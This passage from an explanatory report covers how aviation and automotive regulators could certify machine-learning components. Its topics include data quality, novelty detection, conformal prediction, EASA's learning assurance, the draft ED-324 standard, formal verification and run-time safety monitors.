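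Developers then need to decide how much data to collect. The National Academies committee recommends that developers run a small trial, training the component on increasing amounts of data and plotting its accuracy. Suppose that a detector misses 20% of pedestrians after training on 1,000 images, 16% after 2,000 and 12.8% after 4,000. Each doubling of the data removes a fifth of the errors. If that continues, reaching a miss rate of 5% will take about 74,000 images, and reaching 1% will take about 11 million. Adding a radar may be cheaper than collecting that many images.

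The curve may also flatten before it reaches the target. More data can correct errors caused by too few examples, but not errors caused by missing information, such as a child hidden behind a van. Wrong labels and noisy sensors also limit accuracy. The committee advises developers to find out which kind of error dominates, since a better camera might fix errors that more images would not.

The committee wants developers to specify "dimensions of variability" as well as the number of images, because having many images is of little use if they are all alike. Its examples are the height, width, colour and speed of other vehicles. Developers can film these variations or create them artificially. They should vary the dimensions together as well as one at a time, because a detector that recognises people in dark clothing and people in rain may still miss someone wearing dark clothing in rain.

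### Completeness and representativeness

EASA's concept paper calls a data set complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operating domain, and representative if its key characteristics occur about as often as they will in use. Developers decide what counts as sufficient. Completeness and representativeness conflict whenever something important is rare. If 1 dangerous encounter in 1,000 involves a wheelchair user, a representative set of 10,000 dangerous encounters contains about ten with wheelchair users, which is too few to learn from. If developers add 290 more, the set covers wheelchair users much better, but they appear about 29 times as often as they will in use.

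In the *MLEAP* executive summary, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues accept this as a necessary trade-off. EASA applies its definition of representativeness to training, validation and test data, but the case for requiring representative training data is much weaker, because developers may need to shape that data deliberately to reach the accuracy target for each scenario. Test data can also include extra rare cases if testers give those cases less weight when calculating the overall failure rate, as in importance sampling. A standard should require developers to record how often each scenario occurs in the data and in real use, so that an assessor can check the weights.

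A single verdict on whether data is representative can be confusing, as MLEAP's recordings of air traffic control show. Women spoke in 25% of the 75,836 recordings but make up 4.9% of pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians worldwide. The project's team rated the representation of women as inadequate because it was too high. Another method showed that there were too few recordings of women with Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accents. Removing recordings of women to match the world average would have worsened this shortage, which is more likely than the surplus to cause a misheard instruction.

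### Labels, independence and provenance

People who label images can leave out a box, draw it in the wrong place or give it the wrong name. A standard should set a maximum rate for each kind of mistake. For test data, that maximum depends on how low a failure rate the test has to demonstrate. Developers can estimate the actual rate of mistakes by having two people label the same sample separately, though this misses any mistakes that both people make. Software can also look for labels that differ from a trained network's confident predictions. MLEAP tried this on the aircraft photographs, and the software flagged three labels, all of which were correct. The network had trained on those images, so the trial was unfair, but it shows why a person should check flagged labels before changing them.

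Test data must be independent of training data. If developers cut a video into frames and divide them at random, almost every test frame will have a nearly identical frame in the training set, and the test will mostly measure memory. Dividing the data by street and by day avoids this. Near-duplicates can also enter the data unnoticed. MLEAP's software found them among 3.9% of the training photographs for dents and 2 of the 28 for lightning damage. Reusing test data to choose among models also makes the result less reliable, as the example of 100 candidate detectors showed. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) calls for careful control of this practice.

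Provenance is the record of where each item of data came from and what happened to it. It matters most when something goes wrong. If engineers discover that one camera was out of focus throughout March, they can remove its images only if they know which ones it took. EASA's concept paper calls for developers to trace data from origin to final use and to prevent corruption along the way. The record should also include dates, because street scenes from before electric scooters became common no longer represent current streets. It should identify artificial images too, so that twenty altered copies of one photograph are not counted as twenty separate observations.

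### What MLEAP found about measuring data quality

The MLEAP team wanted to know whether any tool could measure completeness or representativeness directly. They reviewed more than 80 sources, chose the most promising methods and tried them on small data sets before applying them to the aviation tasks.

| Method | How it works | Result on the aviation data |
|---|---|---|
| Search for uncovered patterns | Counts combinations of tags and lists those with too few examples | Found the missing accents among women |
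| Principal component analysis | Reduces each image to two numbers, so that engineers can plot the images and look for gaps | Gaps in the lightning data filled in after the team added altered copies |
| Entropy | Measures how varied the pixels or labels are | Useful only as a rough check |
| Neuron coverage | Records which parts of the network respond to the data | Suggested that the training had worked well |
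| Feature space characterisation | Examines how the classes lie in the network's internal representation | Inconclusive |

Some of the encouraging results are weaker than they look. The altered copies all came from the same 28 photographs, so the fuller plot does not mean that the data cover more aircraft or more kinds of damage. The team judged neuron coverage on a lightning test set of three photographs, far too few to show that a network has learned a sound representation. They also concluded that the images were simple because their average entropy was about 7 bits, compared with theoretical limits of about 20 and 24 bits. But the highest values were close to 8 bits, which suggests that the calculation used 8-bit brightness levels. If so, the limit was 8 bits, and the images were almost as varied as the measure allows.

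The search for uncovered patterns was the most useful method because its output is specific enough to act on. It works only if someone has tagged the data with the right characteristics, so it could do little with the aircraft photographs, which had few tags.

The team concluded that a consistent, absolute assessment of any data set "remains an open challenge", though comparing two data sets was easier. Galibert and colleagues add that almost no dedicated tools exist, and that classification is better covered than tasks such as transcription. The team suggested that regulators begin by asking developers to document how they ensured completeness and representativeness and why they chose those methods, and that experts judge the answers. This is reasonable, but a standard could also require a count of independent examples for every scenario and for every pair of important conditions. An assessor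 can verify these counts without trusting any single score.

### Testing for learned shortcuts

A network trained on a data set that satisfies all these requirements can still learn to rely on the wrong features. If nearly all pedestrians in the domain walk on pavements, representative data will contain that pattern, and a detector may come to depend on the kerb to recognise them. An independent test set will contain the same pattern, so it will not expose the problem.

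The National Academies committee recommends two kinds of test. Explanation tools highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the answer, and mutation tests change something that should not matter, such as the background. In a mutation test, engineers should compare answers person by person. If a detector misses 5% of people against pavement and a different 5% against grass, changing the background changes the result for 10% of people, even though the overall miss rate stays the same.

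Pasting a person into a new scene leaves traces at the edges, and the network may react to those instead of the new scene. Engineers can check for this by pasting people back into their original scenes, where the network's output should stay the same. Explanation tools may highlight a pedestrian's coat without showing whether the network responds to its shape or to a reflective strip on the sleeve, so it makes sense to use them to form a hypothesis and then test it by removing the strip.

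Once engineers find a shortcut, they can change the training data in the same way, for example by showing people against many backgrounds, so that the pattern no longer helps. A mutation test only finds shortcuts that someone thought to look for. Testing on data from a city or hospital that supplied no training data can reveal others, because accidental patterns often differ from place to place.

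### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

During operation, a system needs to detect when it has left its domain and when it encounters something unfamiliar within that domain, such as a horse-drawn carriage on a sunny country road. According to Cima and colleagues, any guarantee about performance on new data requires checking that inputs match the distribution identified during development.

A domain detector identifies when the system has left its domain. The National Academies committee suggests that developers "surround" the domain with examples of every way to leave it, then train a classifier to tell inside from outside. This detector makes errors too, and a camera that works poorly in fog may also be poor at detecting it. Conventional sensors can check position, time and temperature much more easily, which is another reason to define the domain by quantities the system can measure reliably.

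Novelty detectors compare an input with what the component learned in training. They can miss novel inputs because a network represents only the features that helped with its training task. If no lorry in the training data had anything sticking out behind it, the network may represent a lorry with a protruding steel beam exactly as it represents an ordinary one. The detector would then raise no alarm.

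Calibrated confidence helps a system act cautiously when the component is unsure. The committee notes that calibration takes comparatively little data, but the data must closely match conditions in use. Calibration is also an average, so it can hide overconfidence in particular conditions. Suppose that when a detector labels objects with 90% confidence, it is right 92% of the time by day and 72% at night. If a tenth of those objects appear at night, the detector is calibrated overall but badly overconfident at night. A classifier that must choose among known classes can also be very confident about an object that belongs to none of them.

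Conformal prediction gives a more formal guarantee by replacing a single answer with a set of possible answers. Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. Developers run it on 999 separate encounters that it did not train on, measure the error in each and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 990th error is 1.4 metres, they draw a circle of that radius around every new prediction. If a new encounter is interchangeable with the 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order. It therefore has at most a 1% chance of being larger than the 990th, so the circle contains the pedestrian at least 99% of the time.

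This guarantee holds for any network, although an inaccurate one will need very large circles. The guarantee is an average over all encounters and possible calibration sets. If 2% of encounters happen at night, the circles could miss half of those pedestrians and still meet the guarantee if they missed nobody in daylight. Developers can calibrate each scenario separately, but a guarantee of at most 1 miss in 2,000 requires at least 1,999 calibration encounters in every scenario.

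The same method can set the threshold for a novelty alarm. If 999 ordinary inputs are ranked from least to most strange, and the alarm sounds only when an input is stranger than the 990th, at most 1% of ordinary inputs will trigger it on average. The method doesn't guarantee that the alarm will detect novel inputs, because the calibration data contain none.

| Method | What it can guarantee | Assumption |
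|---|---|---|
| Domain detector | A measured rate of missed departures and false alarms | The test examples represent the ways in which the system will leave its domain |
| Novelty detector | A measured detection rate for known novelties | Future novelties resemble the known ones |
| Calibrated confidence | Answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time on average | Cases in use have the same mix as the calibration data |
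| Conformal prediction | The set contains the true answer at least as often as developers chose, on average | New cases are interchangeable with the calibration cases |

All four assumptions concern the future, and a change in conditions after deployment can break any of them.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate domain detector will raise mostly false alarms if the system rarely leaves its domain. Suppose a car is outside its domain for 1 minute in 1,000, and the detector catches 99% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 1% of the minutes inside the domain. In 100,000 minutes, the car spends 100 outside its domain, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms in the other 99,900. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

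To make half the alarms right, developers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 1 in 1,000, but a stricter detector usually misses more real departures. If the same car, with its original detector, spent 1 minute in 10 outside its domain, about 92% of its alarms would be right. The specification should therefore state the false alarm rate, the miss rate and the expected share of time outside the domain, since neither rate is informative alone.

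The absence of an alarm is more informative, provided the detector is as sensitive as its makers believe. With the original figures, when no alarm sounds, the car has only about a 1 in 99,000 chance of being outside its domain. If the detector catches only half of the departures on real roads, that chance rises to about 1 in 2,000.

### What no one can check before deployment

Developers usually test a novelty detector by withholding some kinds of object from training and counting how many it recognises as new. They can repeat this with different numbers of known novelties and extrapolate the trend. The National Academies committee notes that these estimates are valid only if the known novelties represent the future ones, which nobody can test before deployment. More images add little, because a thousand photographs of a kangaroo are still one kind of novelty. To show that the detector misses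 fewer than 1 in 100, developers using the failure-free formula would need about 300 kinds, drawn at random from everything the car will ever encounter. They cannot draw that sample because it would have to include things nobody has thought of.

Using independent teams may reduce the gap. The committee treats close agreement between teams that wrote their requirements separately as an important sign that the requirements are valid. A method biologists use to estimate fish populations from two catches could also estimate how many conditions both teams missed. If one team lists 60 relevant conditions, another lists 50, and 40 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 40, or 75. Together the teams have found 70, so about five are missing. But the estimate assumes that every condition is equally easy to think of. Engineers who trained at similar universities and drive on similar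 roads will tend to miss the same conditions, so the true total is probably higher. When the lists barely overlap, a standard could still use the estimate as a warning that many conditions are missing.

Restricting the domain is the stronger reply. An industrial robot behind a fence, for example, handles a known list of parts under fixed lighting, and engineers can photograph every part from every useful angle. A switch on the gate can detect when someone enters, without any learned component. Conditions can still change, such as when a supplier changes its packaging or a lamp fails. But people in the factory decide on many of the changes, so the operator can require new tests first. Even a model that has learned to rely on the background may do no harm until the background changes, for example when someone repaints the wall.

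Nobody controls an open road in this way. New vehicles, costumes and kinds of debris appear without notice, and can do so in perfect weather on a road well inside the domain. Developers can exclude night, rain and city centres, but not unfamiliar objects, because the car would have to recognise them first. Each exclusion also makes the system less useful and makes it leave its domain more often. SMIRK's limit of one pedestrian and no other traffic makes the detector much easier to specify, but hardly any real road would meet that limit for long.

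## Should approval rest on the training process or on the finished model?

Requirements for data and operating conditions govern how developers make a learned component, whereas a failure rate describes the finished component. A regulator has to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence, and the two leading aviation regulators openly differ. EASA has written objectives for the whole development process, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual applications first and wants more evidence about the trained model itself. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, compares the two approaches. If the regulators cannot agree, companies like these may have to do much of the work twice.

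### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Because engineers cannot trace requirements to a network's weights, EASA moved the checks to the data and the training. It calls this approach learning assurance, a set of planned activities that give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The main challenge, according to an EASA paper quoted in Aviation Today's *EASA awaits industry feedback* (2021), is to guarantee that training on samples will carry over to "unseen operational data".

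The activities form a W, which is two Vs joined together. The first V ends with a trained model that has passed its tests on an ordinary computer, and the second ends with the same model working in the aircraft.

For a network that finds other aircraft in camera images and warns the pilot, developers begin by writing requirements, such as the distance at which it must find a small aeroplane, and stating its operating domain. They collect and label images and divide them into training, validation and test sets. Before training, they record the architecture, the training algorithm and the performance measures they will use. They then train candidate networks and use the validation set to choose among them. The first V ends with a test on images that played no part in training or selection. EASA also wants a numerical limit on how much worse the network might do on new data. This limit is hard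 to derive from training because the bounds for large networks are usually too loose.

The second V is necessary because the tested network is rarely the one installed on the aircraft. To fit it onto the onboard computer, engineers may store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, or rewrite the network for a different processor. If the original network detected a glider with 51% confidence, the converted one might have only 49%, and the glider would disappear from the display. Developers therefore have to document every conversion, show that it has not degraded the model's behaviour, and test the converted network on its final hardware. They also independently verify the data and training steps, then test the complete system against its original requirements.

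EASA lets developers choose the methods for meeting its objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* notes that no regulatory guidance yet covers which tools to use.

In a joint project with Daedalean, the FAA evaluated a network that guides small aircraft to a runway, partly to assess the W-shaped process. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* reports that in flight tests the network identified runways both in and outside its training data. That is good evidence about the network, but to credit the process, the researchers would have to compare this network with others built differently.

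### EASA's AI levels and its two recent proposals

EASA also classifies applications by how much authority the AI has. EASA (2026) describes four levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* gives their subdivisions. The illustrations here are hypothetical.

| AI level | Division of authority | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI analyses information in the background, with no link to decisions | A program that sorts engine sensor records |
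| 1A | The AI helps a person take in information | A camera system that points out other aircraft |
| 1B | The AI helps a person choose | A program that suggests a cruising altitude |
| 2A | The AI acts towards a person's goal, under that person's oversight | A system that flies a diversion the pilot has requested |
| 2B | The AI and a person pursue a shared goal, under human oversight | A system that divides the work of an emergency with the pilot |
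| 3A | The AI decides and acts, but a person can override it | A drone with a remote supervisor |
| 3B | The AI decides and acts, and nobody can override it | A drone with no supervisor |

The AI level is separate from the assurance level, which depends on how bad a failure would be. A display that shows the pilot a runway through fog is AI Level 1 because it only assists the pilot, but it could cause a crash if it drew the runway in the wrong place.

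On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI, in response to the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which apply to aircraft only through aviation rules. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. It includes supervised learning, in which people supply the correct answers, and unsupervised learning, in which the algorithm looks for patterns without them. EASA told Halldale that it would initially limit how critical an AI system can be, and that safety-related systems may not learn during operation. Developers would retrain offline and put each update through a controlled change process.

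The comment period closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not published its responses or the planned second proposal, which will apply the framework to each branch of aviation (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and that systems whose processing nobody can understand are unsuitable. The demand for human decision-making conflicts with Level 2, where the AI can act by itself. The demand for understandable processing, read strictly, would exclude most neural networks at any level. EASA requires only as much explanation as the recipient needs. A pilot may need to see which object triggered a warning, while an accident investigator needs far more detail.

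In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper for comment until 12 August. EASA says the draft extends its guidance to Level 3 AI, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge). mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the opening chapters, describes a new allowance for "net safety benefit". If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

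The allowance addresses a fair complaint that certifiers consider what happens when a system fails but give no credit for the accidents it prevents. However, a collision warning that prevents ten accidents can still cause one, and a lower assurance level would mean less evidence about that failure. If the final text permits a reduction from Level B to Level C, it could also allow functions that the industry's draft standard currently excludes.

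### The draft standard ED-324

That draft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, turns learning assurance into detailed objectives. The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee that produced the Statement of Concerns is writing it. Under the draft, developers assure one or more models and the data processing needed to run them as a single unit, called the machine learning constituent. For the camera system, the constituent would include the code that crops and brightens each image, because even a good network will miss a glider that this code has cropped out. Existing standards still apply to the wider system and to the software and hardware that implement the model.

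SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation, describes the limits of the standard's first issue. This issue covers only models that learn offline from labelled examples and do not change in use. Developers must first assess the hazards, and they cannot use the standard if the resulting assurance level is above C. Level C applies to a major failure condition, Level B to a hazardous one and Level A to a catastrophic one. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed even on initial guidance for A and B. The first issue also excludes unsupervised learning, so part of EASA's proposal would have no matching standard.

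The committee has missed its June 2026 target. Its first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments by April 2025. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026, with use cases and supporting information to follow in June 2027. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's main concern is whether the standard will be ready in time to support the new rules.

### The FAA's objection and its six characteristics

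The FAA is concerned that the draft emphasises how developers build a model over how well the deployed model works. In meetings with industry, it described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements. Applicants would write requirements for each characteristic and then show that the deployed system meets them. The last column gives example requirements, with invented figures, for a network that recommends a cruising level.

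| Characteristic | What it covers | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data | The network picks the same level as a reference algorithm in 99% of cases |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operating domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | It gives no advice if the aircraft's weight is out of range |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error in use | Its advice costs less than 0.5% extra fuel on average |
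| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | The developer has 95% confidence in that fuel figure |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | A 1% change in weight never moves the advice by more than one level |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | The data include every combination of weight, wind and temperature bands |

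The FAA counts behaviour as unintended only when the input is outside the domain. If a camera network fails to detect gliders on a clear day, well inside its domain, that failure would have to show up in the expected error, where a good average could hide it. The list is meant to describe the model, but it also includes data completeness, which is a property of the data, so it still depends on evidence about the model's development.

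The two sides have more in common than it may seem. The W-shaped process includes two rounds of tests on the model, and the committee calls its draft performance-based. The two sides would be most likely to disagree about a network with excellent test results whose developers kept poor records of its training. An assessor who followed the draft closely would have to reject the network, while one who looked mainly at the model might accept it.

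### The Collins cruise-level adviser

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety recommends starting with models that no longer learn, in functions where failure does little harm, and keeps existing rules wherever they are adequate. Collins Aerospace took this route with its Recommended Cruise Level function, in which a compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. The function suggests the best altitude to the pilot, who decides whether to follow it. It is at Level D because bad advice would have only minor effects. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that Collins and the FAA chose such a function so that they could work out what evidence is needed to approve a network without exposing flights to much risk.

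Collins submitted a white paper that described the network's architecture, intended use and operating domain. It explained how engineers collected and prepared the data and trained the network, including their tools and parameter choices. It also gave test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the function's own criteria. Much of this evidence is about process, even though the FAA was the regulator.

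The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance. The FAA recorded it in an approved issue paper, a document it uses to settle how existing rules apply to something new. The method applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum performance for types of equipment. The network was only one part of a larger program, but the FAA did not relax its requirements for that reason.

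An approved issue paper settles how a company can show compliance, which is not the same as approving the product. The case was also easy, because Dmitriev and colleagues had already argued that a network could meet all the objectives of DO-178C at Level D. And because the network replaces an existing algorithm, engineers can calculate a reference answer for any flight, whereas no algorithm can calculate one for a photograph of a glider against a hillside.

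### Which learned functions have regulators certified?

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) stated that commercial aircraft carried no AI components. The leading candidates since then have been two Daedalean products that use cameras to detect other aircraft, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters. Both aim for Level C, so they would be a much harder test for regulators than the cruise-level adviser.

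AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) reported that the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits and that certification was likely by the end of 2025. In October 2025, AOPA, an American pilots' association, still described PilotEye as going through certification. No approval of either product appears to have been announced since. According to *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, Britain's regulator, the CAA, has drafted its own special condition for machine learning, using EASA's framework, because the rules for small aeroplanes lack adequate provisions.

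Therefore, no certified network with a long service record supports either approach. The systems at EASA's AI conference in September 2026, such as a cockpit tool that helps crews compare options, were demonstrations.

### What can engineers prove about a finished network?

Formal verification can prove mathematically that a model's output satisfies a condition for every input in a region, whereas a test checks only one input. Engineers choose the region and the condition. A program then proves that the condition holds throughout the region, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

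Many networks consist of weighted sums, each followed by a switch that passes positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose that x lies between 0 and 1 and a tiny network computes

y = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x).

Engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each of its two terms lies between 0 and 1, so a quick calculation shows only that y is at most 2. The program then splits the region at x = 0.5. The first term is always zero below that point and the second is always zero above it, so y is at most 1 in both halves, which completes the proof.

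Each additional switch can double the number of cases. With 300 switches there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, so the program has to rule out nearly all of them in bulk. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every network.

The best-known early success in verifying neural networks involved ACAS Xu, a drone collision-avoidance system whose tables engineers had compressed into 45 small networks, each with 300 switches. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes how Katz and colleagues verified these networks against exact safety properties. In 2017 they proved that most of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within a stated range of distances and speeds.

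Good advice at each moment does not guarantee that two aircraft will pass safely, because the outcome also depends on how they move. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) used verification tools to determine what advice a network could give in each situation, then calculated every way the encounter could develop from there. Networks inspired by ACAS X were shown to be safe, provided that both aircraft kept within assumed limits on their movement. With looser limits, some encounters became potentially unsafe.

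Verification can also expose faults. Cofer (2023) presented an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The verifier confirmed that the network always turns away from an aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also found that the network does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which is the more dangerous case.

Verification tools can prove simple properties of networks larger than the few thousand neurons that *Bounding the Black Box* gives as the practical limit. Since 2022, the field's annual competition has included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, and the best tools have proved that small changes to a few pixels leave some of its answers unchanged.

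A network's size limits what engineers can prove about it less than the difficulty of defining the inputs a proof should cover. Each ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, so engineers can describe a whole class of encounters by giving a range for each input. A photograph can have hundreds of thousands of inputs, and nobody can define the set of all photographs of gliders. Engineers can prove only that the network's answer stays the same when the pixels of a particular photograph change slightly. This rules out erratic responses to a little sensor noise. But in the next frame the glider has moved, and the pixels along its edge have changed from sky to wing, a much larger change than the proof covers. If the network missed the glider in the original photograph, the proof shows only that it will also miss the glider in slightly altered copies.

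The proof must also apply to the network as it runs on the aircraft. Many verifiers treat weights and inputs as exact numbers, whereas a flight computer rounds them. Rounding rarely matters, but a proof for a Level A function would have to account for it.

### The best case for each side

The strongest reason to examine the training process is that some facts about safety cannot be recovered from the finished model. If developers accidentally copied test images into the training set, the test results would look excellent and the weights would not show why. The same would be true if every picture of a glider came from one airfield. EASA says more generally that the behaviour of a machine learning model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". Good training records also let engineers find every other model that learned from the same faulty data.

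However, the same process can produce different models. Two networks with the same architecture and training data will make different errors if their random starting weights differ. Their training records will be equally good, so only tests or proofs can show which network is safer. Decades of safe flight also support process standards for conventional software, while learning assurance has almost no such history. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes an industry speaker who would judge each feature by "its behavior and its effect on system safety", whether or not it contains a neural network.

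In an FAA report, Paul, Prince and colleagues try using the Overarching Properties, a set of three claims about a product, instead of prescribing a process. Developers argue that they have defined the right behaviour, that the product behaves that way in foreseeable conditions, and that anything extra in it does no unacceptable harm. The report applies this approach to a system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. The third claim is the hardest to support for a neural network, because nobody can separate the weights that produce the required behaviour from the rest.

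A standard could require process evidence wherever the value of a test depends on it. That evidence would cover the origin of the data, the quality of the labels, the independence of the test set, and proof that the tested model is the one on the aircraft. For choices such as the architecture or the training algorithm, the standard could rely on test results instead. Developers would still record those choices, but an assessor would have no reason to reject a network that performed very well in testing because its training method was unusual.

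### What would support approval at Levels A and B?

The cap at Level C falls roughly where measurement stops being practical. At 95% confidence, the failure-free formula requires 300,000 flight hours for a major failure condition, 30 million for a hazardous one and 3 billion for a catastrophic one. If 1,000 airliners each flew 3,000 hours a year with a network running in the background, unable to affect the flight, they would collect enough hours for a major condition in about five weeks, for a hazardous one in ten years and for a catastrophic one in 1,000 years.

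Evidence for Levels A and B therefore has to come mainly from proof, or from a design in which other parts of the aircraft catch the network's errors. Proof is realistic for a function like ACAS Xu. Its tables of 600 million entries amount to a detailed specification, and a computer checking 100,000 entries a second could compare a network with all of them in under two hours. The networks do not reproduce the tables perfectly, so researchers have proposed combining them with a conventional "safety net" that ensures correct output. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents this as a way to certify neural networks.

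An applicant at Level A would also have to prove that the advice is safe between the table entries, under realistic sensor errors and aircraft movements. A separately written program should check the proof, because a mistake in the verifier could otherwise lead to a dangerous network being approved. The tables would need the same scrutiny, since a network that copies them perfectly would reproduce any mistakes in them.

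A camera network has no complete specification, so measured error rates are the best evidence available for it. Even ten years of flights with an unchanged model would support only Level B, and only if the crews or other sensors had noticed every failure. The committee's cap is about right for perception, but it is probably too strict for a small network with a complete specification, because a proof over the whole operating domain would show more about the network's outputs than the tests conventional software must pass at Level A.

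## How far can monitors, backups and human supervisors make up for errors?

Even if nobody can prove a neural network that interprets camera images correct, or test it for long enough, it can be part of a safe machine if something else catches its errors. Conventional code can limit what the machine does, a monitor can hand control to a simpler program, a second sensor can detect what the camera missed, or a person can step in. Safety engineers give a safeguard "credit" when they count it as lowering the calculated failure rate. How much credit it deserves depends mostly on whether it works when the network fails.

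### What a second layer is worth

Suppose a pedestrian detector misses the person in 1 dangerous encounter in 100, and a separate monitor catches 99% of those misses. If the two make errors independently, the share of encounters that both miss is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that in 10% of the detector's misses, the same cause also defeats the monitor. Fog might blind both, or both might have learned from data with no wheelchair users. The monitor still catches 99% of the other misses, so the share becomes

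0.01 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.00109, or about 1.1 in 1,000.

This common-cause failure makes the system about eleven times worse. A more accurate monitor hardly helps, since one that caught 99.9% of the other misses would still leave a rate of 1 in 1,000. Halving the overlap to 5% would cut the rate to 0.6 in 1,000, so designers gain more by making the monitor different from the detector.

Catching a miss is also useless unless the car responds. If emergency braking works 99% of the time, even the independent design fails in 2 encounters in 10,000.

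A standard should credit a monitor according to the share of the detector's actual misses it catches, which may be far lower than its general accuracy suggests. To support a claim that the monitor catches 99% of misses, testers need about 300 misses, all of them caught. If the detector misses once per 100 encounters, collecting those takes about 30,000 encounters. Testing the detector and monitor together for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes the same number of encounters, so adding a monitor saves no testing unless engineers have another reason to believe that the two systems' errors are independent.

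### Safety envelopes

A safety envelope is a set of limits, written in ordinary code, that the machine obeys whatever the learned component commands. Suppose a neural network drives a warehouse robot, and a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object ahead. A robot moving at speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration b, needs a distance of

vt + v² ÷ 2b

to stop. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, braking at 2 metres per second squared and an object 3 metres away, the envelope caps the speed at 2.9 metres per second. The network can be wrong about everything else in the warehouse and the robot will still stop in time.

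That holds only if the object stands still. If it might be a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the speed cap has to fall to about 1.7 metres per second. The scanner must also detect the object, and it may miss a glass door or a forklift tine above its beam. The floor must be dry enough for the assumed braking. The backup can count as protection against the network's errors only if the scanner, the brakes and the code have the level of assurance that the network would otherwise have needed.

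Envelopes work better for learned controllers than for learned perception. Code can reject a steering command of more than five degrees at high speed, but limits on a detector's output cannot distinguish a correct "no pedestrian" from a wrong one. The envelope needs a second source of information about the road to do that.

### Run-time assurance

ASTM's *Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems Containing Complex Functions* (2021), a standard written mainly for drones, describes a more flexible design. A monitor tracks the learned component's commands, the aircraft's behaviour, or both. When a monitored value crosses a threshold, a switch hands control to a recovery function, a simpler program that engineers have verified by conventional methods. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must meet the assurance level required for the hazard, but the learned component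 need not.

A monitor's threshold must leave enough distance for the system to recover before it reaches the safety limit. Suppose a drone must never come within 10 metres of a power line. If it flies towards the line at 10 metres per second, takes half a second to detect the problem and switch, and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it travels another 15 metres. The threshold must therefore be at least 25 metres from the line. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

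Perception can use up most of that time. In a worked example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracking software loses a stopped car ahead after the detector misses it nine times in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames per second, a monitor that reacted only when the tracker lost the car would have half a second to prevent the collision.

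Under ASTM's rules, a design covers a situation only if a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can handle it. If a drone's only recovery function is to climb, its design doesn't cover flying under a bridge, however good its monitor is, and the operator is not allowed to fly it there.

The design lets developers retrain the learned component after approval with little change to the certification. But ASTM advises against using it to make up for a poor component. The failure rate still depends on how often the network needs the safeguards. If they fail on 1 demand in 1,000, a network that needs them every 10 hours causes a failure every 10,000 hours, compared with every 10 million hours for one that needs them every 10,000 hours.

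False alarms carry risks too. If a car's monitor wrongly orders a hard stop once every 1,000 hours, and 1 in 1,000 of those stops injures someone in the car behind, false alarms will injure someone about once every million hours. ASTM recommends that designers specify an acceptable false alarm rate and prevent rapid switching between the main system and its backup.

The US Air Force already uses a system of this kind on its F-16s, in which the pilot is the unassured component. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes over, flies clear and returns control to the pilot. Ancel (2024) reports NASA flight tests on small drones in which the safeguards ran independently of the autopilot and could start an emergency procedure automatically or through the pilot.

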